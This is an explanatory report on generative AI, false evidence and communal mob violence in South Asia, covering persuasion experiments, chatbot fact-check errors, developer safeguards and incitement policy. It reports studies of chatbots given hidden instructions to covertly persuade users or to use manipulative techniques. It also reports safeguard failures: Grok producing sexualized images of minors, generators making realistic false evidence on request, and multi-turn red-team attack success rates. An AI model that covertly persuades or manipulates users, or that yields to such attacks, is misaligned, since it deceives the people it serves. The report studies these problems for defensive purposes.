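The number of views was a poor guide to potential harm. Of the 112 items, 22 had at least a million views, and more than half of these had little or no potential to cause specific harm. The most popular, with over 11 million views, was an image of a protest in Turkey. A fake video of a member of parliament defecting to another party had only about 2,000 views, yet politicians discussed it in the House of Commons. Views are probably an even worse guide to mob violence, because a false warning that reached every adult in Rainpada would have had fewer than a thousand.

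The model is useful for deciding what to check first, but it has weaknesses for predicting attacks. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison noted that its judgments are complex enough that users can reach inconsistent answers, so the team reviewed its results against a common standard. Because the model requires a precedent, a new kind of harm could score too low. The fact-checkers also judged belief in a claim partly from public replies, which they would not have for a private WhatsApp group. The study did not test whether highly rated items later caused more harm than the others.

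### Was false evidence ever scarce?

In 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were exaggerated, because there had never been a shortage of false content and adding more would change little. Someone who needed false evidence could put a new caption on an old picture. In their view, misinformation is limited by whether people see it and want to believe it. Garimella reaches a similar conclusion about India, where the ruling party already had a large network for distributing material on WhatsApp and did not need AI to produce content for it.

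Recent fact checks support the objection. Image and video generators were widely available in the second half of 2026, but people still relied on real footage:

- In August, a video of a robbery in the Bangladeshi district of Feni circulated as an attack by Islamists on a Hindu woman, according to Anika K.
- In September, people shared a video from Bangladesh as evidence that Hindus had assaulted a Muslim man in India, as *Old, Unrelated Video From Bangladesh Falsely Shared As One From India* (Anika K, 2026) explains.
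- In November, posts described a schoolgirl in a real stabbing video as a Hindu whom an Islamist youth leader had attacked. *Video of Schoolgirl Getting Stabbed Shared With False Communal Claim* (Anika K, 2026) reports that she was Muslim and that nothing showed the attacker to be such a leader.

These examples show that a false caption can still turn footage of real violence into false evidence against either community with almost no effort. They cannot show what share of false videos are recycled.

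The objection is weaker for a rumor about one village on one evening. Footage of beatings and frightened children is plentiful, but there may be none that could pass for a particular school, temple or neighbour. Much of the false evidence in 2018 came from far away. AI can quickly produce evidence that fits the place. The Birmingham image, for example, showed an invented attack at a hospital in a named city.

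Synthetic pictures also take away one of the quickest ways to correct a rumor. When a rumor relies on recycled footage, a fact-checker can find the original and say exactly where and when somebody filmed it, as police did with the toll plaza video in Bhopal. A synthetic picture has no original to find, so unless the file carries a watermark that somebody can check, the fact-checker has to look for visual mistakes or show that the event never happened. In 60 of the 112 British items, part of the evidence was that nobody else had reported the event. A lack of other reports is good evidence against a claim that Iran shot down a satellite, because governments and companies would have noticed the debris, but it is weak evidence against a rumor of an attempted kidnapping in a hamlet, which newspapers might have ignored even if it were real.

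Local people can check a rumor about a nearby place by going to look. The Quran in the Cumilla shrine really was on the statue's lap, as anyone who went there would have seen. If somebody had invented the scene with AI, neighbours could have found an ordinary shrine and told the crowd, though this might not have calmed people who were already angry. A synthetic picture of a local event may therefore be most convincing to people a few towns away, who recognize the name of the place but cannot easily visit it. Some of the attackers at Rainpada and Ramu came from outside.

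Simon, Altay and Mercier are probably right that generative AI won't much increase the total amount of false belief, because people can see only so many messages in a day. Mob violence depends more on whether a convincing picture appears in the right place during the few hours when people are deciding what to do. AI plausibly makes that more likely. Neither the Vadodara case nor the Ujjain case proves it, since the first concerned an insult and the second a real demolition.

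### When people dismiss real footage as AI

As people learn how easy it is to fake a video, they find it easier to dismiss a real one. In 2019, the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend", because it benefits anyone who wants to deny what a camera recorded. Honest officials and bystanders may have the same doubt and ignore a real attack because they have seen so many fake ones.

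It can be difficult to separate true from false, as events in the Bangladeshi district of Narail showed in November 2026. On November 18, attackers killed two local leaders of the Bangladesh Nationalist Party in the village of Bendarchar. The party blamed supporters of the banned Awami League. Two days later, people looted and burned houses there in apparent revenge. In *How political attacks in Narail portrayed as widespread communal violence*, an investigation for Dismislab, Abrar and Islam (2026) report that the attackers damaged 60 to 70 houses. Most belonged to families with links to the Awami League, although several denied any political involvement. Reporters found no Hindu residents in Bendarchar. They identified one Hindu-owned house that attackers had burned. It was in another locality and belonged to an Awami League leader.

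Online posts described this as a massacre of Hindus. The first post that Dismislab found appeared at 7:34 that evening and claimed that attackers had looted and burned more than 200 houses. Another post, five seconds later, said that Hindus were among the victims. Dismislab collected 1,130 posts from three days, of which 638 exaggerated the number of houses and 681 made claims about attacks on minorities. A YouTube channel claimed there had been a genocide with 1,153 burned bodies. Accounts in India produced 14 per cent of the posts but received 42 per cent of the Facebook interactions.

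The police responded on November 21 by calling the news of attacks on Hindu homes in Bendarchar false and fabricated and saying that the videos were old and AI-made, according to the Bangladeshi broadcaster Ekushey TV (2026). They were apparently right that the attack was not aimed at Hindus, but houses had burned in the village the day before, so real footage could easily have existed. The statement also combines two different explanations. An old video usually shows a real event from elsewhere, while an AI-made one may show an event that never happened. Without a list of the clips and what was wrong with each, nobody could tell whether the police had also dismissed genuine recordings.

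Other official warnings are similarly broad. In September, bdnews24.com reported that police in the Jessore district had called a video of a fire in a Hindu neighbourhood false and identified six accounts. "False" could mean a staged scene, recycled footage or synthetic media, and each would need a different correction. On December 1, the army warned of AI-generated disinformation on social media, according to *Bangladesh Army warns of AI-generated disinformation spreading across social media* (2026). Such a warning may make people more careful about what they share, but it also makes it easier for anyone who took part in an attack to dismiss a video of it as AI-generated.

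An expert Abrar and Islam consulted fears that repeated exaggeration will lead people to doubt genuine reports of violence against minorities, or to treat them as political tactics. This doubt is most dangerous during an attack. If a family films a crowd outside its house and the local police think the video is another fake, the police may not send anyone. Courts need the same recordings afterwards. Bystanders' videos were important evidence after Rainpada, but a defence lawyer today could ask how anyone knows that such videos are real.

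## What talking to an AI does to belief in a rumor

Someone who doubts a video can ask a chatbot whether it is real. The answer may make them less likely to believe the rumor if it is correct, or more likely if it is wrong. People could also use chatbots to persuade others of an accusation. Researchers have studied AI persuasion in large experiments, but mostly with British and American volunteers who were discussing politics, and none of the experiments involved a crowd.

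### How persuasive a conversation can be

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies, with 76,977 British adults. The researchers instructed 19 language models to argue for one side of a political issue and had participants talk to one of them, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and afterwards. The conversations lasted about nine minutes and moved opinion by about 9 points on average compared with the control group. For one model, GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

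The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, while tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point in total. The models also made more errors when they gave more information. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. But telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a side effect of making so many claims.

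The same researchers made a small open-weight model more persuasive by having a second model pick the best of at least 12 possible replies. This raised its effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching a leading commercial model of the time. Safeguards in commercial chatbots might therefore not stop a determined persuader.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who were paid to research their subjects in advance. AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' own pace, with replies of about 50 words sent after about a minute and a half, and it only tied with debaters who had since received extra coaching. The AI's advantage seems to come from writing a lot very quickly, which is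 little help with people who only glance at a forwarded clip.

Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. After talking to an AI for about seven minutes, participants were more likely to sign a real petition than people who had chatted about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

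In all these experiments, the researchers chose the subject, so Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when users choose it. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were about 1 and 21 percentage points respectively. The effect of the hidden instructions was small partly because 40 per cent of the group never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added features that steered users towards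 economic subjects.

An accusation that a whole town is discussing would come up more often than basic income does. Even so, someone trying to spread an accusation would usually find it easier to post a picture than to get thousands of people to use a particular chatbot.

### Participants in India

One persuasion study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), did include people in South Asia. It tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants, 2,762 of them in India and the rest in Britain and the United States. The topics were public policy, investments and food supplements, and one of the Indian policy questions was about farm subsidies. Some participants talked to a model instructed to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear. Others talked to a model with a hidden goal but no such instructions, and a third group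 read one-sided information cards.

Instructing the model to manipulate raised the share of its replies containing manipulative techniques from 8.8 to 30.3 per cent in the policy conversations, but usually did not make it more persuasive. Both versions of the model generally changed beliefs more than the cards did on policy and investments, while the results on health were mixed.

Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, they were more likely to commit to something, such as signing a petition or giving up part of their payment, although their existing beliefs strengthened less. The comparisons combined the experimental conditions, so this could mean either that AI can push Indian users into action more easily or that these participants were readier to sign or donate, whatever had prompted them. The researchers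 recruited through crowd-working sites, whose users probably have little in common with the residents of a hamlet like Rainpada. The result is a good reason not to assume that British findings apply in India, but it is weak evidence of how Indians would respond to a rumor.

### From a survey to a crowd

A live rumor differs from these experiments in several ways, and the differences do not all point in the same direction.

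The petition results suggest that studies of opinion alone could understate the danger. People who already believe an accusation may need only a push to act on it, which AI seems able to give. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries no risk, so AI's effect on anything as serious as an assault is probably much smaller. Joining a crowd to watch falls somewhere between signing and assault. At Rainpada, far more people watched and cheered than beat the five men.

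The experiments probably overstate the danger because they gave people more contact with the AI's argument than a forwarded rumor often does. In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, reading a 200-word message written by AI moved opinion by about 7 points, roughly a third less than talking to the same model. People often give a forwarded clip less attention than they would give such a message. On the other hand, Indian WhatsApp users judge a message largely by who sent it, and nobody in the experiments received the argument from an uncle or a village group.

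Fear probably makes people easier to persuade than the experiments suggest. A parent who has heard of a kidnapping nearby may feel that waiting is dangerous, unlike someone considering farm subsidies. Akbulut and colleagues found that appeals to fear were associated with smaller changes in belief, and disparaging another group with larger ones, but these are only correlations, and the participants had nothing to be afraid of. Fear would also make a warning written without AI more persuasive, so it does not necessarily increase what AI adds.

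The average effect in these experiments is a poor guide to how a crowd will behave. Each participant answered alone, whereas in Granovetter's model a change in one person's threshold for joining in can turn a broken window into a riot. A small shift in opinion could therefore matter more in one village than a large shift does in another. The experiments also leave out the effect of seeing neighbours act on a message, which would probably add to the message's influence.

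The amount of contact seems the most important of these differences for a mob that forms within hours. A persuasive chatbot needs several minutes with each person, and nothing in the accounts of attacks in India or Bangladesh suggests that the attackers had been talking to one. Someone trying to spread a hostile story would have months, but eight weeks of hidden persuasion had very little effect in the American experiment.

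### People who ask whether a rumor is true

Talking to an AI can also weaken a false belief. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued either for or against the theory. Arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points out of 100 and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6, so arguing against it was not clearly more effective. The standard version of the model produced similar results.

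Telling the model to use only accurate information cut its ability to raise belief by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, but hardly changed its ability to lower belief. The model could still mislead people by selecting which true facts to present. When people received a correction straight after a misleading conversation, their belief fell below its level before the conversation.

The findings on sharing may matter more for rumors. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to publish it. Conversations against the theory cut the share who would publish a post supporting it by 23.9 percentage points, while conversations in favor of it raised that share by at most 8.8 points. People seem to be more careful about what they publish than about what they privately find plausible. They may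 be less careful in a family WhatsApp group, where a mistaken warning has few consequences for the sender.

*Just the Facts* (2026) links larger reductions in conspiracy beliefs to factual argument rather than rapport or storytelling. New rumors are therefore a hard case, because few facts are available in the first hours. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested the method soon after two American shootings, the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The analysis covered 472 people in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second, all of whom suspected a conspiracy.

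Conversations of about seven minutes with an AI lowered belief in a rumor by roughly 7 points more than a chat about cats and dogs did, and by about 6 points more than a list of 15 checked facts did. In conversations about Trump's attacker, about whom almost nothing was publicly known, the model relied less on evidence. It more often stressed how much was still unknown, recommended credible sources and asked people what evidence would change their minds.

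These experiments come closest to a live rumor, but they began three days after the first shooting and six days after the second, whereas the questioning at Rainpada turned into a chase within about half an hour. The researchers had also instructed the model to argue against the conspiracy theory, which would be a bad instruction for a rumor that might be true. The conversations about Kirk had no effect on support for political violence, perhaps because that support was already very low. There is no evidence yet that correcting a belief in this way makes an attack less likely.

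People may also be no better at judging the next rumor on their own. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 British and American adults over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real, discussed them with a chatbot, judged them again, and then judged new headlines alone. Discussing the headlines with the chatbot raised accuracy on them by about 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new headlines was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because people missed more fakes.

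The decline doesn't prove that the chatbot damaged anyone's judgment. Participants' accuracy at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers mention tiredness as a possible cause, and the study had no comparison group that worked without AI. The safer conclusion is that participants learned no lasting skill from the conversations.

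### Wrong answers about breaking news

The chatbot in that experiment was unusually reliable because the researchers had first removed the six items it misjudged. Ordinary chatbots make such mistakes in public. After the stabbings on a train near Huntingdon, England, in November 2025, Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery* described two tools that treated AI-generated pictures as real. When users asked Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, about one image, it answered that the image "appears to be a genuine photo", according to Full Fact. An AI overview from Google Lens, an image search tool, called the same image a still from a BBC news report and linked to a BBC article about the attack. The Independent notes that the article did not contain the image.

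Chatbots also make the opposite mistake and discredit real images. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* adds that Grok repeatedly labelled a real photograph of the Glasgow fire as AI-generated. During the war with Iran in 2026, people asked Grok about pictures of freshly dug graves for victims of a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab. According to ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026), some of its answers placed the graves in Jakarta, and others explained the pictures differently. During an attack, such an answer could be worse than none, because it would give the police another reason to dismiss a real video.

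Some chatbot errors may come from rumors already in circulation. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that Grok mistook footage from Minab for the scene of a 2021 school attack in Kabul. At the time, some people on X were claiming that the strike on the Minab school had never happened. A chatbot that draws on recent posts during a panic could likewise repeat the rumors in them, and its answer would look like another independent source.

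None of these mistakes happened during unrest in South Asia, but one involved Indian footage. A viral video claimed to show asylum seekers arriving in the English port of Dover, but it apparently showed crowds on a beach in Goa. Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* reports that the AI overview for a still from the video repeated the false claim. Google replied that its overviews rely on search results and rarely invent things. Even if that is true, an overview could still repeat a rumor about a village that news websites seldom cover, because most of the search results could be copies of the rumor. The problem may be worse in local languages, since AI has been weaker in many of India's less-used ones.

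It is hard to say how often chatbots get breaking news wrong. In February 2026, Full Fact began putting neutral questions to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models just before it published each fact check. It found multiple errors. In one, Grok treated an AI-generated image of burning ambulances as a real scene from an arson attack in London. Fact-checkers choose difficult claims, so the error rate for ordinary questions is probably lower. Newer models may also do better, but they still need accurate local information.

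### How a model should answer during unrest

A chatbot's answer during unrest has to be useful even when little reliable information exists. The attacks in India, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka suggest five rules for people who ask whether a rumor is true. (Requests for help in writing an inflammatory message are a different problem, and call for a refusal.)

| Rule | Reason | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
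| Say what is confirmed, who confirmed it and when the model checked | Facts can change within an hour, and officials can be wrong | Partly tested: factual conversations reduce false beliefs, but these experiments did not test giving the time of the check |
| Avoid naming suspects | Rasraj Das and others suffered for posts that nobody had shown were theirs | Not tested in these experiments |
| Decline to guess a culprit's religion | A guess can turn one crime into an accusation against a whole community | Not tested in these experiments |
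| Point to local emergency or fact-checking services | Police, or a tipline run by people, may be able to find out what a model cannot | Partly tested: Costello and colleagues saw the model recommend credible sources more often after the Trump shooting, but did not test the effect of this separately |
| Admit when it has no local information | A confident answer based on distant events can mislead | Partly tested: the same conversations stressed what was unknown and still reduced belief |

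Suppose a parent asks one evening whether kidnappers have taken a child from the next village. A good answer would give the latest police statement, if any, and the time it was issued. It would add that the model has no information about what is happening in that village tonight, and that a lack of news reports does not show whether the rumor is true. It would not describe what the kidnappers might look like. It would give the emergency number and advise the parent to call the police about a suspicious stranger rather than gather neighbours to confront him.

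A model without up-to-date information needs to make this clear. In 34 of the conversations after Kirk's death, the model wrongly denied that anyone had murdered him, probably because its training data ended before the killing. During a riot, an equally confident denial could lead people to stay in a dangerous street.

The rule about suspects is harder to apply when the user already has a suspect's name. If the model refuses to discuss that person at all, the user may take the refusal as confirmation. The model would do better to say that nobody has established who made the post, and that an account in someone's name doesn't prove they used it.

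Sometimes the religion of the people involved is known. In Kandy in 2018, the men who had beaten the lorry driver were Muslims, but repeating this would have supported the hostile story. It was more useful to say that all four were in custody, because people were claiming that the police had released them. But when a rumor misstates a victim's religion, as the posts about the stabbed Bangladeshi schoolgirl did in November 2026, a correction has to mention the victim's actual religion. The rule should therefore forbid guesses about religion but allow facts that people need to correct a false claim.

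Researchers could test these rules by showing people in India, Bangladesh or Sri Lanka an old rumor with the names changed, varying the chatbot's answer, and asking whether they would forward the message, call the police or go outside to join their neighbors. The test would also need to include rumors that turned out to be true, because an answer that calms everyone is dangerous if a child really is missing.

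## Training models to refuse inciting material

When someone asks an AI model to write a warning about child kidnappers, the model has only the request, any attached files and the earlier conversation. It usually can't find out whether a child is missing, which WhatsApp groups the warning will reach, or whether frightened villagers are already looking for strangers. Developers who want a model to refuse dangerous requests have to train it to decide without these facts.

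### What a request does and doesn't reveal

A model that can search the web may find reports of a riot in Dhaka, but it would have found nothing about five strangers sitting under a tree near Rainpada. The user can explain where the material is going, but the explanation may be false. The service may know which country a request comes from, but the people at risk may live in another, as when Elias Hossain, in New York, told a crowd in Dhaka where to go.

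Many legitimate requests look like harmful ones. For example, a user might ask for a short warning that somebody has tried to abduct a child outside a named school. A police press officer might need one after a real attempt, and a scriptwriter might need one for a message on a character's phone. A reporter might want the rumor written out to explain that it is false. A content moderator might ask for 50 invented warnings to train a filter, which looks more suspicious than a request for one warning from someone who wants to frighten a village.

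Instead of complying in full or refusing, a model can often help with a legitimate request in a form that is less useful for deception. A police alert can name the station that issued it and give a number to call. A news report can present the rumor as a rumor, and a film scene rarely needs to name a real village or show a real neighbour's face. None of these measures is secure, since a user can delete a line of text as easily as somebody cut the ending from the Karachi safety video.

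Pictures and recordings give a model somewhat more evidence to judge by than a written warning does. A photorealistic scene of people in recognizable religious dress attacking patients in a named hospital is suspicious whatever the user says about it. With a voice note, it matters most whether the voice imitates a real person, which is easier to tell if the user has uploaded a sample of that person speaking.

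### Five layers of safeguards

Developers usually combine several safeguards, because each one catches requests that the others miss.

The first layer is a written policy that sets out what users may not do and gives staff a standard for training and testing. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published with the model in April 2026, describes a content policy that defines what the model must not produce, how it should refuse, and what it can safely offer instead.

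Developers train a model to refuse by showing it many requests with good and bad responses, and rewarding the good ones until the model applies the pattern to new requests. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, but still answer neutral questions asked for factual, historical, educational or preventive reasons. This description fits someone planning an attack better than someone making false evidence, because a person who wants a picture of an invented abduction doesn't ask for tactics.

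The third layer checks the prompt. A separate program called a classifier scores how likely each request is to break the rules, and the service blocks or reviews requests that score above a chosen threshold. The fourth layer checks the output before the user receives it. This can catch a harmful picture made from an innocent-sounding description, and can also clear a request that sounded worse than the result. Companies do not necessarily apply these checks to every subject. The *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) from xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, describes filters for weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but none for incitement.

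The last layer is monitoring accounts over time. OpenAI explains that a single message may seem harmless when a pattern across conversations does not. Its automated systems flag accounts, and trained staff then read the surrounding conversation, because software may detect a worrying signal but miss the intent behind it. If staff find a serious violation, they can close the account and the same person's other accounts. The help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a similar mix of automated systems and human review.

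Reviewing an account's requests together matters more for rumors than for most kinds of misuse. A reviewer can learn very little from one picture of a frightened child, but the same scene set in six districts and captioned in four languages looks like a campaign. Someone could hide that pattern by spreading the requests over several accounts, which is presumably why Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids using multiple accounts to generate similar inputs that break its rules. However, a charity translating a genuine safety notice for six districts would produce much the same pattern, so a person should review the requests before the company bans anyone.

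Complaints are a weaker source of information here. Li and colleagues point out that the usual ways of holding somebody accountable fail when generative AI harms people who never used it. A chatbot user can click a button to report a bad answer, but a man whose neighbours have received a fake picture of him has no such option and may not know which company's model made it.

### What the companies prohibit

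All five large American developers prohibit promoting serious violence in some form. Their rules differ more on hate, and most on invented events.

| Company and date of the rules | Incitement and hate | Invented events and false evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Bans violence, including hate-based violence, along with threats and intimidation | Bans deceit in general, and realistic likenesses of people that could confuse viewers without their consent. No separate rule on events |
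| Anthropic, current in late November 2026 | Bans inciting hateful behavior and promoting violence against people or property | Bans deceptive information about groups, people or events, and conspiracy stories that target a group |
| Google, December 2024 | Bans hate speech and incitement of violence | Bans deception in general, but its specific rules cover impersonation, expertise, government, health and the origin of content |
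| Meta, for Llama 3 | Bans content intended to incite or promote violence | Bans creating or promoting disinformation |
| SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), August 2026 | Bans promoting critical harm to human life. Does not mention hate or incitement by name | Bans fabricating evidence and portraying a person in a false light |

The full documents are OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) and Anthropic's policy.

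The third column matters more for the kidnapping rumors. The warnings that preceded the killings in Maharashtra mostly named no religion and did not openly call for an attack. A rule against hate would have missed them, and a rule against incitement might have missed them too. Anthropic's rule on deceptive information about events covers such a warning directly. SpaceXSI's policy has the least on hate, but its rule on fabricated evidence would cover a fake video offered as proof. Under OpenAI's and Google's policies, a moderator would have to rely on their general language on deceit.

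Blasphemy accusations differ because the danger comes from the claim about who posted the picture. Rules on impersonation and false attribution fit Rasraj Das's case better than rules on religious offence. However, a model would seldom be able to apply them, because someone can make the picture in one program and then post it from an account in another person's name.

Several companies allow exceptions for legitimate work. Google may make them for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or where the public benefit clearly outweighs the harm. Anthropic says its ban on impersonation doesn't cover clearly disclosed parody, satire or fiction. The scriptwriter and the moderator would both need exceptions like these, and a model has to rely on their own account of what they are doing.

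Rules can also become more detailed without becoming stricter on every point. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) barred users from misleading people about the nature and source of outputs, "including images". The 2026 version drops the mention of images but still forbids misleading others about the use of AI. It also adds the rule on fabricated evidence and another against removing watermarks.

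### How the tools behave in tests

A written rule is weak evidence of what a model will do. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that Grok made and published sexualized images of minors, apparently against its developer's policy. Later that month, *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for families, rated Grok's overall risk unacceptable and its content moderation failing. These findings concern children's safety, and Grok may handle incitement differently, but they show that a clear prohibition can fail publicly on a service where generated images can spread widely without leaving the site.

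In October 2025, NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sources, gave OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 20 false claims and got realistic videos supporting 16 of them. In December 2025, it tried 30 false claims on Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro and got a picture for every one. The sets were small and NewsGuard was trying to get false material, so the results do not show how often ordinary users make it. OpenAI and Google may also have tightened their safeguards since. The tests suggest that safeguards in late 2025 stopped few requests that were objectionable only because the event was invented.

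Limits on gore do not help much either. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* describes internal standards that allowed Meta AI to show adults, including elderly ones, being punched or kicked, as long as the image did not show death or gore. This limit is reasonable for a film or a cartoon, but a false accusation can incite violence with a much less graphic image. The Birmingham hospital image could have frightened people without showing any wounds, and an image of young men from one community kicking an old man from another would stay within the standards.

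Meta says it tested Muse Spark before and after adding protections, and that the tests covered its policies on violence. Its report also compares Muse Spark with three competitors in text conversations. In one test, another AI model adapted its approach over several turns to try to get an answer that broke the content policy. In a second, the researchers counted refusals of harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

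| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.6% | 8.3% |
| Muse Spark | 44.6% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 2.1% |

These figures only partly support the trade-off that developers often describe between safety and helpfulness. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the most attacks and also refused the fewest harmless requests, but nearly a third of the attacks still succeeded against it. Refusal training probably works better against a casual or impulsive request than against somebody who keeps trying. The scores combine all kinds of forbidden content, so they do not isolate incitement, and all four models date from the spring of 2026 or earlier.

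### The Rabat test for incitement

International law defines incitement more carefully than any company policy does. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights obliges states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Experts who met in Rabat, Morocco, in October 2012 adopted a plan for applying it, which appears in the UN human rights office's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013). According to *Threshold test* (2022), a one-page summary, a statement should count as a crime only if it meets all six parts of the test at the core of the plan.

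| Part of the test | What a court considers | Can a model judge it? |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Social and political conditions when the person spoke | Partly. It may know the history but not the mood that evening |
| Speaker | The person's standing with the audience | Rarely. The user may be anonymous, and someone else may publish the material |
| Intent | Whether the person meant to incite; recklessness is not enough | Sometimes, if the user reveals it |
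| Content and form | How direct and provocative the statement is, and in what style | Yes, in a language the model handles well |
| Extent | Reach, frequency, and whether the audience could act | Hardly. Many variants from one account are a clue |
| Likelihood, including imminence | Whether the statement would probably lead to action against the group | No, beyond a rough guess |

A model can therefore judge one part of the test well and three others a little. It can hardly judge extent and likelihood, the two parts that distinguish an ugly remark from one that starts a riot. The test shares several elements with Benesch's dangerous speech framework but adds intent. Courts need intent to punish someone, but a company needs it less if it only wants to prevent harm.

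A developer who uses the Rabat Plan's test can reasonably set a lower bar for refusing a request than a court would for convicting a person. A court rules after the speech, while a model decides beforehand whether to help. A refusal is also milder than any court penalty, and the user can still write the text alone. The Plan separates speech that deserves criminal punishment from speech that may justify a civil suit and speech that only raises concern about tolerance. But the bar shouldn't be very low either, because millions of people get their answers from a few companies, and a person whom a model refuses gets no hearing.

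The test also leaves out much of the material that leads to mob attacks. It covers hatred of a national, racial or religious group, but the warning that reached Rainpada was about strangers. It requires intent, which the relatives who forwarded that warning did not have.

OHCHR's plan calls on states to repeal blasphemy laws, and it describes a pattern in which real incitement goes unpunished while states use vague laws to persecute minorities. The police in Bangladesh fit that pattern when they held Das for months and were slow to act against the mob. A model that refused every request to mock a religion would in effect apply its own blasphemy rule. Models should instead be strict about invented accusations against a religion's followers and relatively permissive about criticism of its beliefs.

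### Why most flagged requests are harmless

Even a good filter produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are attempts to make inciting material. If its filter catches 90 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, it will flag 90 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones each day.

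- Harmful requests flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- Harmless requests flagged: 9,999,900 × 0.01 = 99,999
- Total flagged: 100,089

Only 90 of the 100,089 flagged requests are harmful, or one in 1,112. In general:

share of flags that are correct = (harmful requests × catch rate) ÷ all flagged requests

The filter's catch rate is already high, so improving it would change little. Even a filter that caught all 100 harmful requests would still raise almost 100,000 false alarms. Lowering the false alarm rate would help, as would applying the filter to a group of requests in which harmful ones are more common.

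The company must then decide how to handle flagged requests. If it blocks them all, it turns away 99,999 people who did nothing wrong. If people review them at one minute each, a single day's requests take about 1,670 hours, or more than 200 eight-hour shifts. The company could instead use the flag only to trigger a slower check by a stronger model, which costs less and would probably remove most of the mistakes.

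Unrest changes the calculation because it concentrates harmful requests. Suppose riots break out in one district, and 20,000 of the day's requests come from it or mention it. If 20 of these are harmful, the rate is one in 1,000 instead of one in 100,000. The company can keep the filter as it is or switch to a stricter setting that catches 95 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones.

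| Requests checked | Harmful | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Flags for each harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 million, usual setting | 100 | 90 | 99,999 | 1,112 |
| The district's 20,000, usual setting | 20 | 18 | 200 | 12 |
| The district's 20,000, stricter setting | 20 | 19 | 999 | 54 |

Most of the gain comes from choosing the right place to monitor. At the usual setting, the district produces 218 flags, which one person could review in under four hours. The stricter setting catches one more harmful request but adds about 800 false alarms. That may be worthwhile if the request is for a realistic video of a burning temple, since one such video could be enough to set off violence, but it is not worthwhile for written text.

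The tool would also wrongly refuse people who need help at that moment, including residents translating a police notice, reporters describing the attacks, fact-checkers examining a picture, and families writing to ask for protection. If most of the district's residents belong to a minority, a company would be giving that minority worse service during an attack on it. A narrower rule would do less damage. For a few days, the tool could refuse to make photorealistic scenes of violence or desecration set in the district, while still producing text and drawings and answering people who are checking a rumor.

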